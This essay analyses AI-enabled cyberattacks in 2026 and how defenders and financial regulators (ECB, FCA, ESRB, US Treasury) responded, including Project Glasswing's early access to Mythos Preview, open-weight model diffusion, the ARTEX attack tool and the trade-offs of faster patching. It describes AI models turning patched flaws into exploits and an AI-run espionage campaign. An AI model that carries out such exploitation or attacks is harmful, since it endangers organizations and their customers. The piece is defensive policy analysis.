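Defenders have had more warning this time than in any of the earlier cases. Researchers have expected automated attacks since a US defense agency's contest in the mid-2010s, when one entry found almost 14,000 distinct flaws in a version of Linux. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform cyber operations within months. The attacks that the NCSC describes began to rise about three months later. But NHS trusts also had warning before WannaCry, and that warning was more useful because it named a patch to install. A general alert about AI can help organizations recognize the threat sooner without making it much easier to decide what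 to do.

Defenders' early access to the same tools has no real precedent. In April 2026 Anthropic formed Project Glasswing with companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase so that they could use Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic later opened the program to security teams that apply, with three levels of access (Anthropic, 2026). AISI staff used leading models on a copy of their own research platform in a two-week exercise, and found and fixed several real faults. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

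Those patches protect only the organizations that install them, and the median firm in Verizon's data takes 43 days to finish patching even flaws already under attack. Early access may therefore widen the gap between strong and weak organizations. It also gives attackers more published patches to study, and Mythos Preview did well in Anthropic's tests at turning patched flaws into exploits.

EternalBlue depended on one flaw, so a hospital that installed one patch was safe from it. AI-enabled attackers look for any weakness, so ransomware is a better comparison than the NSA leak in this respect. To defend against them, an organization has to continually update its inventory of systems, limit what it exposes to the Internet and fix old mistakes.

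The last difference matters most for planning. A slow organization eventually catches up after a single jump, but with repeated jumps it stays behind by as much as attackers improve during its total lag. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, an organization with a 12-month lag would finish preparing for tasks about one-sixth as long as those attackers could automate by then. With a 24-month lag, the tasks would be about one thirty-fourth as long. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more damage, and the pace may slow, but shortening the lag helps more when the threat keeps growing. AISI had the same difficulty with its own test, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and which models solved the first time it was used.

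### Open-weight models and the NSA leak

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't suspend an abuser's account or withdraw the model later, so a release is as permanent as the Shadow Brokers' publication of the NSA's tools. Both give many people an ability that a few well-resourced organizations controlled.

Defenders have a very different amount of time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks than they had for EternalBlue. The NSA reportedly had EternalBlue for more than five years before the leak, and the public had a patch for only 31 days before the exploit appeared. KBY Technologies reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. The NCSC accordingly expects open models to match the abilities that beat Zero Energy during 2027. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos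 Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Defenders can plan around these forecasts, whereas nobody outside the NSA could have foreseen the date of the leak.

A leaked exploit also becomes less useful as machines are patched. Five years after WannaCry, few machines on the public Internet were still vulnerable to EternalBlue. A model that can turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits remains useful to attackers after each patch, because they can use it on the next flaw.

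ARTEX is an early sign that such tools are hard to recall. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on October 8, about three months after its release. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the Internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. The removal clearly did not stop the tool from spreading, but the count can't measure the number of attackers, because some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers and some users hid theirs.

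ARTEX is a program that directs an AI model, so its power depends on that model. According to Martin, the NCSC attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to such programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A better open model could therefore strengthen attackers who already have the program, without anyone releasing a new attack tool. If the forecast for 2027 is right, organizations have months to prepare. The pipeline regulator issued its first two directives in less time than that, but the electricity industry needed longer, a year, to draft its fastest recent standard.

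## How regulators and firms responded to AI-enabled attackers in 2026

Financial regulators responded to AI-enabled attackers within weeks of the Mythos announcement, one of them on the same day. They held meetings and issued letters, guidance and warnings, mostly asking firms to apply existing rules faster. Only the European Central Bank (ECB) told firms to produce something by a fixed date.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Assumption it revises | Does it bind? | Lag it bears on |
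|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve meeting with bank chiefs | Banks can wait to prepare until a dangerous model is on general release | No | Recognition |
| Mid-May | ECB call for faster patching | Existing patch cycles are quick enough | Not in itself | Recognition |
| May 15 | Joint statement by the UK authorities | Highly skilled attackers are scarce | No | Recognition |
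| June | Five Eyes statement | AI will change attacks only over several years | No | Recognition |
| July 7 | Warning from the European Systemic Risk Board | Defenders have time to test each patch | No | Recognition |
| July 7 | ECB letter to bank chiefs | Current budgets, staffing and patching are adequate | In effect, for a plan by October 31 | Decision |
| July and September | Papers from the Bank for International Settlements | Better AI tools help both sides equally | No | Recognition |
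| November 19 | UK practices on AI | Fixing flaws at intervals is enough | No | Decision |
| December 3 | Reported warnings to European authorities | Supervising banks is enough, without pressing software makers | No | Recognition |

### A private meeting in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered bank CEOs at the Treasury on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Many of the CEOs were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He said Bessent had gone through the risks with the CEOs "to make sure that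 they were aware of them."

Anthropic said that day it had been discussing the model's abilities with the government. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell believes the meeting resulted from those talks. If so, American officials recognized the jump before the public did, and they warned the banks while Anthropic was still withholding the model from most users.

The warning went directly to five chief executives in a private briefing, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, reported that American regulators had still set no formal expectations at the end of May, and that the ECB's letter in July also covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Parts of four large American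 banks therefore had a dated demand from the ECB before they had one from American regulators.

### Britain's preference for guidance

On May 15 the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, said that current AI models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and worked faster and more cheaply. They asked firms to fix more flaws more quickly, reconsider spending on outdated systems and check whether they had suitable insurance. According to a note at the end, the statement is not meant to introduce new expectations.

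In September the FCA followed with a review of how several firms were coping. Its advice was mostly questions, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists. It suggested that firms ask where bottlenecks are likely when they check, test and install patches, and whether they can rank flaws by how exposed they are and whether an attacker could combine them. The questions are useful to a firm that has not mapped its own delays, but the answers are not shared outside the firm.

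The regulators published two documents on November 19. The first is draft guidance on cyber risk, which clarifies how existing rules apply and adds no new ones, according to Shepherd (2026) in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*. Firms can comment on it until February 26, 2027. The second is a set of "effective practices" on AI, which is not part of the consultation or the regulators' formal expectations, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026).

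The practices, the weaker of the two documents, make the larger change to the threat model. In them, the regulators say that attackers with advanced AI can use a flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months. They want firms to move from periodic patching to exposure management, which means looking continuously for anything an attacker could use, including mistakes in settings, and starting with systems that outsiders can reach. A bank that scans its network on the first of each month may take a month to notice a server accidentally exposed on the second. The attacks the FBI described in December relied on errors of this kind, which faster patching would not correct.

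Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended the approach: "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." The electricity industry's outdated password requirements support his point. But guidance mainly helps firms that don't know what to do. The May statement warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed, and many of them presumably knew they were underinvesting.

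### The ECB's October 31 deadline

The ECB, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, went further. In May Frank Elderson, a member of its board, urged banks to patch faster under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), according to Cygnus (2026), in *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks*. DORA is a 2022 EU law that requires financial firms to manage their technology risks. On July 7 Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, asked each bank's chief executive for an action plan by October 31, with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and a timetable (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*).

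The letter's legal force is indirect. Buch wrote that banks "should" submit the plans, and unlike CISA's June directive, the letter sets no deadline for fixing flaws. But the ECB inspects and scores these banks, and the law firm Linklaters (2026) describes the letter as drawing leverage from DORA, which already binds them. The ECB sent the letter 91 days after the Mythos announcement. It could move fast because, like the American pipeline regulator after the Colonial attack, it didn't have to wait for a new law.

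The ECB had probably settled on the October 31 deadline at least 12 days before Buch wrote to the banks. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system and can issue warnings but not orders, published a warning on the same day as her letter. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) is dated 12 days earlier and already includes the deadline, although someone may have updated the text before publication.

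Buch told banks that AI made existing risks arrive faster and on a larger scale, rather than creating entirely new ones. The annex asks boards to check whether they have enough staff, money and capacity for change, and to assume that attackers will get past the outer defenses. After its 2009 breach, Google stopped assuming that its outer defenses would keep attackers out.

Banks submitted plans, and on December 7 Buch said in a speech in Paris that the ECB was reviewing them and would share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) also reported the review. Euronews (2026) reported in July that supervisors intend to discuss each plan with the bank and then look for common weaknesses across the sector.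 Until they publish the results, outsiders can't tell how many plans were late or promised improvements without the money to pay for them.

Other ECB evidence suggests that many banks have a lot to do. Its latest annual review found deficiencies in cybersecurity and technology at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). That report appeared on November 20, so plans submitted three weeks earlier could hardly have affected it. Buch had also asked banks to deal with weaknesses that supervisors had already identified, some in a 2024 stress test. Banks knew about those problems long before Mythos, and new plans will speed up the fixes only if banks have people to carry them out.

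The ECB tried to free up some of those people by postponing its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offering to adjust inspections case by case. This is a sensible concession, because collecting evidence for supervisors takes up the same staff's time, as it did at electricity companies. But supervisors will wait five months longer for data that could show whether banks are improving.

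### Project Glasswing and differential access

Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, approached the delay differently, by trying to give defenders a head start. Policy researchers use the term differential access for cases where developers give defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than people who might misuse it. The advantage lasts until attackers get a comparable model. The ESRB expects that they eventually will, through leaks, theft, their own development or open release.

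It is hard to say how much the members fixed because of Glasswing. Published totals, such as the Linux kernel project's, don't separate flaws found with Mythos from flaws found in other ways. A count of repaired flaws would also overstate the benefit while many machines still lack the patches.

Suppose a widely used program has 100 flaws, and attackers can find half of the unfixed ones. Defenders fix 5 flaws before attackers get a strong model, or 50 if defenders have early access to it. The table shows how many flaws attackers could then use on an average machine. The second row uses Qualys's figure for known-exploited flaws still open after four weeks in 2025.

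| Situation | Defenders fixed 5 flaws | Defenders fixed 50 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine has the patches | About 48 | 25 |
| 35% of machines lack the patches, and attackers have learned from them where the flaws were | About 49 | About 43 |

In the second row, early access provides less than a third of its full benefit. The rest comes only as organizations install the patches, so a program like Glasswing depends on how quickly non-member companies patch.

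Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, also focus on access. *A Mythos moment* (2026), a July bulletin, argues that AI strengthens both attack and defense but that the costs may favor attackers. The medium-term effect depends on who can use the most advanced tools, who has the computing power to run them and what each side stands to gain. In September the BIS's Financial Stability Institute published *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a longer paper on the threat and policy responses. Both publications give their authors' own views and place no duty on banks.

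The ESRB is more critical of selective access. It points out that the leading AI developers are outside the EU and that smaller institutions have less money and fewer specialists. In its view, giving the models only to certain types of institution or certain countries would fragment Europe's single financial market. Banks are closely connected, so one poorly defended bank could also endanger the others. JPMorgan Chase is an example of how uneven the position can be. The group was a Glasswing partner from the start, but its European unit received the same ECB letter as banks that were not partners.

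The argument for a small group is that the model could leak from any member. That argument weakens as comparable models spread, and by the end of 2026 security teams could already apply for access. But opening the program to more organizations does not guarantee better security. British regulators said in November that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence," and that firms need to check its output because the same model can give different results when it repeats an assessment.

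### Faster patching and the risk of outages

The main practical objection to the regulators' advice is that hurried patches can break things. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Banks test patches first, partly to avoid such failures, and testing takes time.

According to the ESRB, firms are losing the time they had to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. People who discover a flaw have usually given the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details, and experts then needed days or weeks to write a reliable exploit. AI models can now write one in minutes or hours. The ESRB warns that if many critical patches arrive together, banks may have to choose between leaving flaws open and testing patches less, which risks outages. In August, the chair of the Financial Stability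 Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told institutions and their technology suppliers to expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

In an example with invented numbers, a bank installs 500 patches a year. Each untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million outage, and ten days of testing reduces that chance to 0.1%. Skipping every test would cause about five outages a year instead of one every two years, and would add $45,000 to the expected cost of each patch. If a successful attack would cost $50 million, skipping a test is worthwhile only when there is more than a 0.09% chance that attackers will use the unpatched flaw against the bank during those ten days.

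Most flaws are probably below that threshold, because attackers never use the vast majority of them. For a flaw that criminals are already exploiting on Internet-facing systems, the chance might be 2%, and waiting ten days would cost an expected $1 million. The bank should therefore rush a few patches and test the rest. AI-enabled attackers make this policy harder to follow because they increase the number of flaws that can't wait.

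In May, the FCA and its partners asked firms to fix flaws faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so." UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, reports that the Bank of England's July assessment linked shorter patching times to a greater risk of disruption. In November, the British regulators encouraged automatic patching, especially hot patching, which updates software without interrupting the service. A bad patch installed this way can still cause an outage.

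Officials have been less clear about how much planned downtime they would accept. Buch asked banks to review their risk limits, including those affected by more frequent patching, and a board could use that review to approve more maintenance hours. But neither Buch's letter nor the May statement includes a figure or a promise of leniency for a bank that takes a payment system offline on a Sunday to patch it. Like the NHS managers who put off patches to avoid disrupting clinics, a bank manager who fears a supervisor's reaction to an outage has a reason to delay patching. A clear allowance for planned interruptions would remove that reason with little downside.

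Banks also can't install patches that suppliers haven't written. Buch said banks remain fully accountable for the technology services they outsource and suggested writing faster patching into contracts. A large bank may manage this, but a small one may not. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, December 3, 2026) reported that European authorities had themselves faced calls to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. EU law is slowly moving in that direction. The Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of hardware and software to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, applies in full only from December 2027, 20 months after the Mythos announcement.

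### What firms say they have done

Surveys suggest that firms have changed their spending much less than their opinions. In 2025, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found that about 60% of business leaders believed their companies had faced an AI-enabled attack, but only 7% had deployed AI defenses and 5% had raised security spending significantly. BCG advises companies on AI and security, so it benefits if readers conclude that they are behind. The survey also came before Mythos.

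A newer survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 88% of respondents expected the cyber abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, according to Financial News. Respondents most often reported increased management attention to patching and vulnerability management (64%). The regulators have nothing to sell, but the firms had a reason to sound concerned because they were answering their own supervisors. The published results also measure only attention, which costs firms much less than employing engineers.

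The two surveys can't be combined into a trend because they put different questions to different people. The BCG survey covered action, as did the survey of plant operators after Stuxnet. Repeating BCG's questions in 2027 would provide more evidence about the effect of Mythos than another survey of expectations.

Firms appear to be reporting more incidents. In October 2026 the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, 52% above the previous 18-month peak in May 2025. The rise may reflect more attacks, which would be direct evidence about attackers, but it may also reflect better detection or greater willingness to report after months of official warnings.

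### What nobody can observe yet

Regulators' recognition lag was short if the jump began with the Mythos announcement, but longer if the evidence began in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign run largely by AI, five months before the meeting in Washington. By July, officials had many warnings to draw on. The ECB's letter lists 13 pieces of guidance from British, European, Australian, Canadian, Singaporean and industry bodies, including the Five Eyes statement.

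The decision lag varies more. The largest euro-area banks' plans were due 207 days after the announcement. British firms won't see final guidance until after the consultation closes, 325 days after the announcement, although the rules the guidance explains already apply to them. The ECB could shorten the remaining delay for some banks by publishing the results of its comparison of the plans.

Outsiders can't yet measure how long firms take to carry out their plans. A plan submitted in October 2026 may set dates in 2027 or later, especially for replacing old systems. Verizon's latest patching data predate Mythos, so the next edition should be the first to cover several months after it. The ECB's delayed questionnaire is due in February 2027. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans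 frontier AI stress test* (2026), and is preparing an exercise to test regulators' own readiness, in which authorities coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once.
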